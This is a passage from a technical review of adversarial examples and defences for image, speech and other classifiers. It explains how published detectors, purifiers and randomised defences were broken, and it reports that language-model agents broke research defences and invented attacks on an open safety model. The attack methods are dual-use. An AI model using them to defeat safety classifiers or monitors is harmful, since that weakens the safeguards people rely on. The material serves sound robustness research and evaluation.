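The earlier tests had failed for different reasons. k-Winners-Take-All is designed to mask gradients. It keeps only the largest values in each layer and sets the rest to zero, so a tiny change to the image alters which values are kept and makes the score jump. The attackers smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random points near the image.

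The networks trained to differ from each other had no masking, but the original evaluation stopped the attack after ten steps. Tripling the step size lowered accuracy from 48% to 26%, taking 250 steps then lowered it to 10%, and using three restarts lowered it to 7%. A different kind of attack, which starts from a heavily altered image and works back towards the original, fooled the networks on the remaining images.

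The original paper on the error-correcting code defence reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5 (ε = 0.5), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. That is enough to turn every photograph the same uniform grey, so no classifier could sort them into ten categories better than by guessing. The paper's test attack had therefore missed altered images that would fool the classifier. The cause was a numerically unstable calculation in the defence, which failed soon after Tramèr and colleagues removed that calculation.

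Mixing the input with random images did little more than hide an adversarially trained network behind noise. Without the mixing, that network scored 42.5%.

One of the thirteen was the speech defence that compares the transcript of the first part of a recording with the start of the full transcript. Its inventors' adaptive attack failed on some recordings even with no limit on the distortion, which is one of the five signs. Tramèr and colleagues fooled both the recogniser and the check every time by optimising for the full recording and for its first quarter, half and three-quarters together. The check made the attack only slightly louder, raising the typical largest change to the waveform from 41 to 46 on a scale of 65,536.

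Some ideas behind these defences may still have some value. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image, and the classifier trained on such images kept about 10% robust accuracy even without the reconstruction step. Ordinary training usually leaves none, though 10% is still far below the published claim.

### Cleaning the input

Purification is an attractive defence because it requires no change to the classifier and, in principle, works against any perturbation. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN both used a model of ordinary images to replace a suspicious image with a similar, more typical one. The hope was that adversarial examples lie outside the range of typical images, so that this replacement would remove whatever made them adversarial.

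That hope was flawed because Defense-GAN's own generator can produce adversarial examples, as Athalye and colleagues found by searching among its images. A perfect cleaning step would return such an image unchanged, but the actual step altered it slightly, which probably explains why the attack succeeded only 45% of the time.

Later purifiers use diffusion models, the kind of network behind many image generators. The defence first adds noise to the input x:

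x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z,

where z is random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a is between 0 and 1. A network trained to remove noise then restores a clean image in many small steps. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1 and a is 0.9. A perturbation of 8 brightness levels is 0.063 on this scale and shrinks to 0.06, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.32, about five times as large. The noise swamps the perturbation, and the network fills in what a typical image would contain. Lowering a hides more of the perturbation but also more of the picture.

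This defence is random and runs a network many times, which are two of the obstacles that Athalye and colleagues described. Early tests handled both badly. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review of robustness testing, Kassis and colleagues showed in 2025 that the earlier figures came from incorrect gradients and cleaning each image only once. With correct gradients and enough random draws, the robustness collapsed. A second group independently reached the same conclusion.

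The number of runs matters because an attacker can often try again. If an altered image causes an error in 30% of runs, a test with one run per image gives a robust accuracy of 70%, but an attacker who submits the image ten times has a 97% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.7¹⁰). The defender could clean the image many times and take a majority vote, which would give the right answer almost every time at a 30% error rate. But the 2025 attack also defeated majority voting, so it must have caused errors in most runs. Talluri recommends at least 50 runs per image and notes that the work covered only images, leaving purifiers for sound untested in this way.

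Simpler cleaning steps do no better. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) reports tests on screenshots of web shops, which an AI agent has to read to act. Against attackers who did not know about the defence, accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added noise. When the attackers used BPDA for the compression and averaged over the noise, techniques that Athalye and colleagues had published eight years earlier, accuracy fell to 8.3% with compression and 12.1% with noise. The perturbations were large enough to notice and the samples were small, but the drop is much too big to be chance.

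### Detecting an attack

A program can also reject a suspicious input instead of correcting it. An attacker then has to fool both the classifier and the detector, but Carlini and Wagner evaded ten published detectors in an early test of this defence, according to Zhang and colleagues.

One of the thirteen defences shows how. It adds random noise to an image and raises an alarm if the scores change in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce abnormally confident errors, and attacks that look for the smallest change tend to stop abnormally close to the boundary. Both are easy to spot, and the inventors reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead took an ordinary image xₜ from another category and searched for a perturbation that gave the altered image the same scores z:

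minimise ‖z(x + δ) − z(xₜ)‖₂².

A detector that looks only at scores has very little basis for flagging an input whose scores are ordinary. The detection rate fell to 17%, and then to zero when the attackers also averaged over the noise. At that point, the detector flagged more unaltered images than adversarial ones.

Newer detectors are tested better. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) presents a way to reuse a detector after its owner replaces the classifier, and tests it with four attacks that target the classifier and the detector jointly. In *Provable Adversarial Detection*, Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026) also provide mathematical guarantees. Their method rounds each pixel to a nearby prime number, so that 0.38 becomes 0.37 or 0.41 depending on a secret bit, then checks whether an image has similar neighbours in the rounded data and in a network's internal representation.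 They prove that adversarial examples produce a mismatch under certain assumptions, and report strong results, including against adaptive attacks.

This guarantee depends on the assumption that an adversarial example has an unusual position in the network's representation, but the attack that copies an ordinary image's scores was designed to avoid that. The secret bits also protect less well than fresh randomness, because an attacker may learn a secret that stays the same.

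### A fixed set of attacks

Many of the broken defences had failed because their inventors chose unsuitable attack settings. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020, takes away most of the choices. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if the classifier gets it right under all of them:

- APGD-CE is PGD with the usual classification loss and a step size that shrinks automatically when progress stalls.
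- APGD-DLR is the same search with a different loss.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary, then checks whether it fits the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It alters random square patches and keeps the alterations that bring the classifier closer to an error.

The loss in APGD-DLR is

−(score of the correct category − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score).

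The division makes the new loss immune to a common kind of masking, in which large gaps between scores make the gradient vanish. In another of the thirteen defences, the top score was near 0 and the others near −200. With those scores, the gradient of the usual loss is about 10⁻⁸⁷, which a computer normally rounds to zero. If the top three scores are 0, −200 and −210, the new loss is −200/210, or −0.95, and multiplying every score by a thousand would not change it. Square Attack covers cases where no loss gives a useful gradient.

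Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models. Talluri reports that they measured lower robust accuracy than before in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks defended image classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack. To keep the ranking meaningful, it accepts only classifiers that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Each rule excludes one of the three causes of masking that Athalye and colleagues identified. The rules also exclude most purifiers, which therefore need separate tests.

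A leaderboard score, like any measured robust accuracy, is only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy. Talluri mentions a later attack, Margin Decomposition, that reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did on 16 of 20 defended models. The score also applies to only one kind of budget. When researchers tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each, accuracy under the worst attack was below random guessing, even for models whose average accuracy had improved.

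### Agents as attackers

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) tested this in *AutoAdvExBench* by asking language-model agents to break published defences. The set contains 51 implementations from research papers and 24 that other researchers had rewritten as clearly written course exercises. An agent receives the code, a budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images. It breaks a defence if accuracy on the altered images is less than half the accuracy on the originals.

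| Agent | Exercises broken | Research code broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

The defences in the two groups use similar ideas, so the gap comes mostly from the code. In a March 2025 version of the paper, Carlini, Rando and colleagues traced where the agents got stuck. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22. A single gradient step worked on 13, and a full attack on 11. In one case, an agent replaced a missing gradient with the sum of the pixel values, which is useless as a direction for the attack. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

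These are largely programming problems, and the scores come from 2024 and 2025 models, so 37% is probably well below what agents can do now. Agents have since begun inventing attacks too. In *Claudini*, presented at ICML in 2026, they had access to more than 30 published attacks on language models. The best of their new attacks succeeded up to 80% of the time against an open safety model, compared with less than 50% for existing methods.

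In the March 2025 tests, each attempt to break a defence cost between $0.51 and $3.74, so anyone proposing a defence could afford to have an agent attack it first. A successful attack would reveal a weakness, but a failed one might only mean that the agent couldn't get the code to run.

### Testing a physical system

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that progress has been slow even on small perturbations of images, partly because of careless testing. A car or a heart monitor is harder to test than an image classifier.

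Tests of a defence differ in how much access they give the attacker. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defence should at least withstand someone who knows the model's design and training method and can send it queries. That is a sensible standard for claims about a defence, but a poor estimate of everyday risk, because someone who puts tape on a road sign usually has no such access. *RedPhys* (2026), a platform for testing models that interpret or act in the physical world, uses 12 attack methods that don't require seeing inside the model. Those that need gradients get them from surrogate models. A manufacturer would learn most from running both kinds of test, because the difference in results shows how much safety depends on keeping the model secret.

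Physical tests also need many more repetitions than they usually get. If an attack fails in all three drives, its true success rate could still be as high as 63%, because an attack that works 63% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.37³) of failing three times in a row. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 failures in a row. The tests of four commercial cars used only three runs per combination, so their overall result is much more reliable than the result for any single combination.

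The tester also has to measure what the whole system does. For a car, that means running the tracking software and all the sensors, and recording whether the car brakes or changes course. Repeating the same drives without the attack is just as important, because a detector can miss a pedestrian even when nobody is attacking it.

Official documents don't yet settle how to do any of this. NIST's 2025 taxonomy gives regulators and engineers a common vocabulary for attacks and defences but doesn't set a passing score. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate degree, and it names adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It doesn't specify an attack, an attack budget or a minimum score. Talluri cites a study by Panfili and colleagues that found legal difficulties in turning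 the article's wording into technical standards. As adopted in 2024, the Act was due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 and to those built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

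## Adversarial training and what it costs

Of the nine defences attacked in 2018, the two that held up both used adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples generated along the way. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues wrote its goal as a single objective:

minimise, over θ, the average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) ], where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

θ stands for all the network's weights, L is the loss, and the average runs over the labelled training images. The inner problem, the max, is an attack that looks for the permitted change that raises the loss most. The outer problem is ordinary training, except that it minimizes this worst-case loss. If the true worst-case loss on an image is low enough, no change within the budget can make the network misclassify it. PGD only estimates the worst case, so a network trained this way has no such guarantee.

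### One training step

For CIFAR-10, a step with a budget of 8 brightness levels goes like this:

1. Take a batch of photographs with their correct labels.
2. Hold the weights fixed. Start each photograph at a random point within the budget and take seven PGD steps of 2 levels.
3. Compute the loss on the altered photographs, still with the correct labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
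4. Move the weights a small step against this gradient, discard the altered photographs and take the next batch.

The effect of adversarial training on the weights is easiest to see in a linear classifier with two inputs. Suppose a cat has a value of 0.5 for visible ears and 0.01 for a faint pattern that people overlook, a dog has −0.5 and −0.01, and both weights are 1. Ordinary training on the cat raises both weights, because both inputs point to the right answer. An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.02 turns the cat into (0.48, −0.01). Training on that version still raises the weight for ears but lowers the weight for the pattern. Training on the attacked dog does the same, so the second weight shrinks until it stays close to zero.

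Step 3 treats the altered photographs as fixed, although they depend on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the function is smooth and the attack finds the exact maximum. Neither condition holds for a deep network under PGD, but the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues.

### Why it held up

Adversarial training produces an ordinary network with different weights. It adds nothing that blocks the gradient, so a tester can attack the network with standard tools.

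The results of adversarial training also depend on the strength of the training attack and the size of the network. Networks trained against FGSM with a large budget failed under PGD because they had learned to handle only the narrow set of images that FGSM produces. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes put every image in the same category, although they could learn the task from unaltered images.

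Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 87.3% of clean images and 45.8% of images perturbed by 20 steps of PGD. On RobustBench, their model scores 44.04% under AutoAttack, so years of better attacks have lowered its accuracy by less than two points. Four other defences from 2019 and 2020 listed there score between 0% and 1.35%.

### From 44% to 75%

The table tracks robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 8 levels. All rows but the last come from RobustBench as of April 2026.

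| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | PGD training on the standard photographs | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic images | 93.3% | 70.7% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| 2025 | A vision transformer, trained for much longer | 95.8% | 75.0% |

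The last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, AAAI 2025). The earlier leaders were convolutional networks, but this model is a vision transformer, which compares distant parts of an image directly.

Synthetic images come from a diffusion model trained to imitate the CIFAR-10 photographs. Wu and colleagues varied the share of these images in the training data for a smaller transformer. With real photographs alone, the network reached 56.9% accuracy under 40 steps of PGD and 77.2% on clean images. With 90% synthetic images, it reached 73.8% and 94.4%. The synthetic images probably help by providing more variations than the network can memorise, since the generator learned from the same photographs and can add little new information about the classes. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so convolutional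 networks probably gain less.

Larger models and longer training add a few more points of accuracy. The original transformer reached 71.3% under AutoAttack, and 72.5% when trained three times as long. A larger transformer reached 72.2%, and 75.0% when trained five times as long.

### How far scale could go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, tried to predict where this progress ends. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. For perfect synthetic images, their main formula for the loss is

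loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants fitted to the results. More weights shrink the first term and more images shrink the second, but E remains however much anyone spends.

According to the formula, the previous leading network had too many weights (267 million) for the data it trained on. A network with 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored about one percentage point higher. Training with much more computation produced the 73.7% in the table.

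In the long-range forecast, robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Getting close to that ceiling would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time. The study's own record-setting model took more than 10²¹ operations, so the forecast extends about a billionfold beyond anything trained in the study, and the exact ceiling is unreliable. It seems much safer to conclude that reaching robustness by scaling alone would take an impractical amount of computation.

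To test whether people would do better, Bartoldson and colleagues then had three members of their team classify the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong. The three averaged about 64% accuracy, some 25 points lower than on the unaltered versions. If people got all the other 7,371 images right, their overall score would be 90.46%, very close to the predicted ceiling.

The researchers judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid, meaning that the picture no longer fitted its label. In 39% of these, the attack had made the picture look so clearly like something else that most of the human judges made the same mistake as the network. Without the invalid images, the network scores 79.5% and people score 96.5%. The human score is partly circular, because the judges' answers helped to decide which images counted as valid.

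This human baseline is rough. It comes from three team members, a small and unusual sample, and the attacks were made on a network whose errors they then inspected, not on the people themselves. But 100% is still the wrong target for this test because of the invalid images. To score 100%, a network would have to label some of them as horses when people see birds.

### Scores that later attacks lowered

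RobustBench lists a "best known" figure beside each AutoAttack score, because a defence can be overadapted to AutoAttack, as earlier ones were to PGD. Which of the two figures is used decides which network ranks first. MeanSparse, an extra operation that suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal values, raised the AutoAttack score of Bartoldson and colleagues' network from 73.7% to 75.28%. An attack that used a smooth stand-in for the operation when computing gradients lowered that to 73.10%, slightly below the network without MeanSparse. The same thing happened on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a version with 100 categories, where the score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, below the original network's 42.66%.

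New modules can look more effective under PGD than under AutoAttack. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) added a module that rescales a small network's internal values. Accuracy rose by 9.5 points, to 58.7%, under 20 steps of PGD, but by only 3 points, to 47.3%, under AutoAttack. Much of the 9.5-point gain may therefore come from making PGD less effective. The transformer's 75.0% is also an AutoAttack score, though its standard design has no added operation of this kind.

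On ImageNet, where the usual budget is 4 levels, the RobustBench leader has 62.1% robust and 78.8% clean accuracy. It also uses MeanSparse, and the 62.1% is its AutoAttack score, so that figure may be a point or two too high. RobustBench doesn't list every model, and it left out the transformer on CIFAR-10, so a better ImageNet model may exist. Scaling up is harder here because, as *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) explains, every training step includes an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training step with a ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as one without.

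### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean accuracy without saying what the same network would achieve with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, published in July, supplied the comparison for all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench. The gap is

clean accuracy of the robust model − clean accuracy of an ordinary model.

Comparing an adversarially trained model with the best ordinary model ever published exaggerates the loss of accuracy, since the ordinary model may be far larger or have a better design. Bunzel therefore also looked up published results for ordinary models with the same network design. He found an exact match for 90 models and used a closely related design for another 94. The table gives the average gaps in percentage points.

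| Images and budget | Models | Best ordinary model | Same or related design | Same design only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 20 | −7.7 | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels | 98 | −12.0 | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| ImageNet, 4 levels | 30 | −17.9 | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels | 38 | −29.5 | −17.5 | −14.0 |

These averages mix 2024 models with much weaker ones from 2018 and 2019. Bartoldson and colleagues' network has 93.7% clean accuracy and ordinary networks of the same family have about 96%, so the gap for the best CIFAR-10 models is closer to 2 points than to 8. But this comparison doesn't control for training data. Many leading robust models were trained on millions of synthetic images that weren't used for the ordinary ones, and those images may hide part of the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

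Whether the price is worth paying depends on how often attacks happen. If a share q of inputs is under attack, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

An ordinary network might have 96% clean accuracy and zero robust accuracy. The 2024 network, with 93.7% and 73.7%, makes fewer errors overall once attackers control more than about 3% of the inputs. For the 2017 network and its ordinary counterpart, the break-even point was about 15%. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which is more reasonable for sorting photos than for driving a car.

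### Is the trade-off unavoidable?

Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, which concluded that the trade-off is inherent, not a result of poor training. A variation on the cats and dogs example shows how. Suppose the ears are visible in only 90% of photographs, while the faint pattern is in all of them. An ordinary classifier can use the pattern and get everything right. A classifier that must withstand changes of 0.02 can't rely on the pattern, so it has to guess when the ears are hidden, which limits it to 95% accuracy however it is trained.

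The example proves that a trade-off can exist, but doesn't show how large it is for photographs, if there is one. Others argue that a better definition of robustness would reconcile it with accuracy. The invalid images lend some support to this argument. If an attack during training alters an image of a horse so that people see a bird, the usual objective still rewards the answer "horse", which teaches the network a mistake. Bartoldson and colleagues found preliminary signs that training attacks do produce such images.

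There is also direct evidence that much of the early cost was avoidable. Many recent models use TRADES, a version of adversarial training that minimises

loss on the clean image + β × (largest change in the output within the budget).

When Wu and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1% and robust accuracy fell slightly, from 71.2% to 70.7%, although a larger β should trade clean accuracy for robustness. Over the years, clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 have risen together. Some trade-off may well remain, particularly with 100 or 1,000 categories, but nobody has separated the part inherent in the data from the part that better training could remove.

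### Defended systems that fail together

If robust networks all rely on similar features, their remaining weaknesses may be similar too. The 2017 results were an early hint of this. PGD attacks built on an ordinary network lowered the robust network's accuracy only from 87.3% to 86.0%, but attacks built on an independently trained robust copy lowered it to 64.2%.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, July 2026) examined the question with stricter tests of transfer. The usual test allows changes of 16 levels and counts any wrong answer, so an attack can succeed just by damaging the picture. Wang and colleagues lowered the limit to 4 levels for their main test and used only images that every system had classified correctly beforehand. They also tested targeted attacks, and attacks between an ordinary and a robust network of the same design.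 Under the usual test, the best of seven attacks built on an ordinary network fooled three other ordinary networks 71.9% of the time on average. With 4 levels, that fell to 14.3%.

Among four adversarially trained classifiers of different designs, plain PGD attacks transferred 5.8% of the time on average. Direct attacks with full access to these classifiers worked only about 30% of the time, so transfer succeeded roughly a fifth as often. For ordinary networks, PGD transferred 2.8% of the time, although direct attacks almost always succeeded. An attack designed for transfer did no better than PGD on the adversarially trained classifiers.

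Part of the overlap could come from a few borderline images that are hard for any robust classifier. To check for a deeper similarity, Wang and colleagues mapped whether raising each pixel value would increase the loss, decrease it or barely change it. The maps were similar between robust networks but had almost nothing in common between ordinary ones.

The overlap was larger among hardened CLIP encoders inside LLaVA-1.5. Attacks built on the FARE encoder fooled LLaVA-1.5 with the Sim-CLIP encoder 11.6% of the time, compared with 12.8% for attacks built on Sim-CLIP itself. Both encoders started from the same kind of encoder and worked with the same language model, so this is a favourable case for transfer. A hardened encoder that many developers reuse would pass on its remaining weaknesses to their systems.

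Wang and colleagues built attacks through one fast diffusion purifier, which cleans inputs before they are classified, and tried them on eight other purifiers, including blurring, JPEG compression and five newer diffusion methods. With 4 levels, the attacks succeeded 79.5% of the time on average against the eight purifiers, ranging from 58.0% to 96.2%. The average is 80.4% if the classifier with no purifier is included. Ordinary PGD, which ignores the cleaning, fooled the same eight systems about 16% of the time.

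The purifiers themselves may not share a weakness. All eight protected the same ResNet-50, which had no defence of its own and which the attacker knew completely. A perturbation that survives strong cleaning should survive weaker cleaning too, and the classifier then fails as it would without any defence. This also fits the poor results in the other direction, where attacks built through a simple blur fooled the diffusion purifiers DiffPure and ContrastDiff less than 9% of the time. Either way, an attacker who has the classifier doesn't need to know which purifier is in use, even if a company keeps its choice secret or switches between several at random.

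### Changes not seen in training

Adversarial training protects mainly against the changes allowed during training. On MNIST, the accuracy of the network trained by Mądry and colleagues dropped sharply when the attack made changes slightly larger than the training limit.

A different norm can get around the training even when the total change is smaller. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values. Changing each by 8 levels out of 255 gives an L2 size of

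(8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.7.

An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change a single value by 0.5, or about 128 levels, which is sixteen times the largest change the network saw in training. Stickers and patches make even larger changes.

Training against one kind of change can give some protection against others. The MNIST network kept fairly good accuracy under L2 changes large enough to confuse people, though the test used only PGD and may have overstated the network's robustness. The network's design can also help. Singh, Croce and Hein trained ImageNet models only against L∞ changes. Replacing the first stage, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a series of convolutional layers made the models more robust to L1 and L2 changes as well. A developer can also include several kinds of change in the inner problem, but only those the developer anticipates.

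### Sound, radio, laser scans and heart recordings

The objective can be used for any input with a gradient, but the results outside images are fewer and harder to compare. Fine-tuned speech recognisers that Nafez and colleagues trained with this objective made far fewer errors under attack. Also training them against a better-informed attacker weakened some of that protection, much as training against one kind of image change can leave a classifier vulnerable to others.

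Liu and colleagues built a purifier for radio that outperformed adversarial training against PGD attacks. Its advantage may not hold if an attacker targets the purifier and classifier together, because image purifiers also looked strong until they were tested that way.

Adversarial training is harder with LiDAR because the inner problem, finding the strongest attack, is harder to solve. PGD works well on images because it reaches almost the same loss from any starting point, but the gradient search that Cao and colleagues used to place false laser points often got stuck. A detector trained on attacks from such a search might learn to resist only those attacks, as networks trained on FGSM did.

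For adversarial training on heart recordings, the smoothed attack of Han and colleagues would be more sensible than ordinary PGD, because its changes look more like a real heartbeat. Training on Jia and Liao's slow perturbation with the original labels would be dangerous, because it would teach the network to ignore a sign of a heart attack.

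## Randomised smoothing and provable guarantees

A provable guarantee consists of a radius around one input and a proof that no change smaller than that radius can alter the classifier's answer, whatever the attack method. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test inputs that a classifier gets right with a guaranteed radius of at least r. For a given classifier and budget, certified accuracy is a lower limit on the true robust accuracy, and measured robust accuracy is an upper limit.

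Randomised smoothing is the method that scales best to large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave it its standard form in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Two other groups had already proved guarantees for the same procedure, but with smaller radii.

### A vote among noisy copies

The method starts from any classifier f and adds random noise with a standard deviation of σ to every value of the input. The smoothed classifier's answer is the one that f gives most often over many noisy copies. To find that answer and its radius, Cohen and colleagues did the following:

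1. Classify 100 noisy copies and note the most common answer, A.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many of them f labels A.
3. From this count, calculate a lower limit p on the true probability that f answers A. The chance that p is too high is at most 0.1%.
4. If p is above one half, report A with the L2 radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, give no answer.

As in the sphere theorem, Φ⁻¹ turns a share into a number of standard deviations.

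To see why the radius holds, suppose an attacker changes the input by δ. All the noisy copies then shift by δ too. Many different classifiers would label a share p of the original copies A, and the proof looks for the one that loses the most votes after the shift. That worst case is a linear classifier whose boundary is at right angles to δ. Along the direction of δ, the noise has a standard deviation of σ and the boundary is Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from the input. The attack uses up ‖δ‖/σ of them, which leaves A with a share of

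Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

The linear classifier's share of the votes stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Every other classifier with the same p keeps at least as large a share, so the result holds for any f, including a deep network whose inner workings are not understood. Nobody can prove a larger radius from p alone, because f might be that linear classifier.

### What a radius of 1.16 covers

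With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. If the attacker spreads the change evenly over a photograph's 150,528 values, here scaled from 0 to 1, each value can move by

1.16 / √150,528 ≈ 0.003,

or about three-quarters of one of the 255 brightness levels. The guarantee also covers less even changes, such as moving a single value from 0 to 1.

Most attacks in use are far larger. A change of 4 levels to every value, the usual ImageNet budget for adversarial training, has an L2 size of 6.1. A patch of 50 × 50 pixels that changes each of its values by 0.5 has an L2 size of 43. The guarantee doesn't cover attacks of these sizes, though they may still fail.

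Higher resolution doesn't necessarily weaken the guarantee. If every pixel becomes a block of 4 × 4 identical pixels, the same visible change has four times the L2 size. But a classifier can average each block, so it can tolerate four times as much noise, and the radius also grows fourfold. Cohen and colleagues make a similar argument. But *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing* (2020) shows that for idealised categories occupying a bounded region, the largest possible radius shrinks as the number of dimensions grows. The results are compatible because enlarging a picture only repeats information. The paper also shows that heavy noise can make a narrow category disappear, since most noisy copies of its members fall outside it.

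### A denoiser in front of the classifier

An ordinary classifier does badly on very noisy photographs, so p is too low to give a useful radius. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their networks on noisy images, which lowered accuracy on clean images. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) instead put a specially trained denoiser in front of an existing classifier. The same proof applies because the denoiser and the classifier together count as f.

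*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) replaced the special denoiser with a public diffusion model, without changing either the model or the classifier. Purifiers also use diffusion models this way, but they guarantee nothing because they lack the count and the formula. A single denoising step worked better than the usual long sequence, probably because each further step adds new noise and destroys some information about the original.

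Two groups improved on this. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, searched for noise that the denoiser removes badly and trained the classifier on the resulting images. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, trained one network to denoise and classify in a single pass. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet. Each figure uses the noise level that works best at that radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row.

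| Method | Radius 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on noisy images, 2019 | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Special denoiser, 2020 | 33% | 14% | – | – |
| Public diffusion model, 2022 | 71.1% | 54.3% | 29.5% | 13.1% |
| Single network, 2025 | 64.0% | 51.2% | 32.6% | – |
| Training on badly denoised images, 2025 | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

The last row has the highest figures, but it comes from only 100 test images, so each figure could be off by about 9 points either way. The comparison between the 2022 and 2025 methods also depends on the size of the classifier. When Lei and colleagues repeated the 2022 method with a classifier the size of their smaller network, it reached 61.0% at radius 0.5 and 41.4% at radius 1.0, so a good part of the 2022 method's 71.1% came from using a larger classifier.

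On CIFAR-10, the 2022 method reached a certified accuracy of 65.5% at a radius of 0.5 after fine-tuning. The adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues had a measured accuracy of 70.9% under attacks of the same size. The smoothed system benefited from a classifier pretrained on far more images, but the figures suggest that a guarantee needn't reduce accuracy much at small radii.

Some papers also report the average certified radius, which is a poor summary. The radius has no upper limit as p approaches 1, so a few easy images can dominate the average. In *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024) found that training methods that raised the average made classifiers consistently less robust on hard images.

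### The cost of counting

Even if every noisy copy gets the same answer, a finite count can't prove that p is exactly 1. At 99.9% confidence, 100 unanimous copies give a radius of at most 1.5σ, 10,000 give 3.2σ and 100,000 give 3.8σ. The last tenfold increase adds little, and most images don't get unanimous votes. Lei and colleagues found that going from 10,000 to 100,000 copies raised certified accuracy by at most one percentage point in their tests.

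In 2019, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. The smaller network of Lei and colleagues takes 6 seconds with 10,000 noisy copies, but a car at 30 mph travels 80 metres in that time. Getting an answer without a guaranteed radius is much faster. Cohen and colleagues did it in 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of photographs. An attacker can raise that share with a change just inside the guaranteed radius that makes the vote nearly even. The classifier then gives no answer instead of a wrong one, but a car could still fail to recognise a stop sign.

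*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by treating the network as nearly linear around the input and calculating how noise would spread its scores. The method was up to 494 times faster on small devices. The paper gives a theoretical justification for the resulting radius, but its confidence limit covers errors in sampling from the approximate distribution, not errors in the approximation. The approximation may be inaccurate because a linear estimate works best for small changes and smoothing noise is large.

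### Bounding the network's outputs directly

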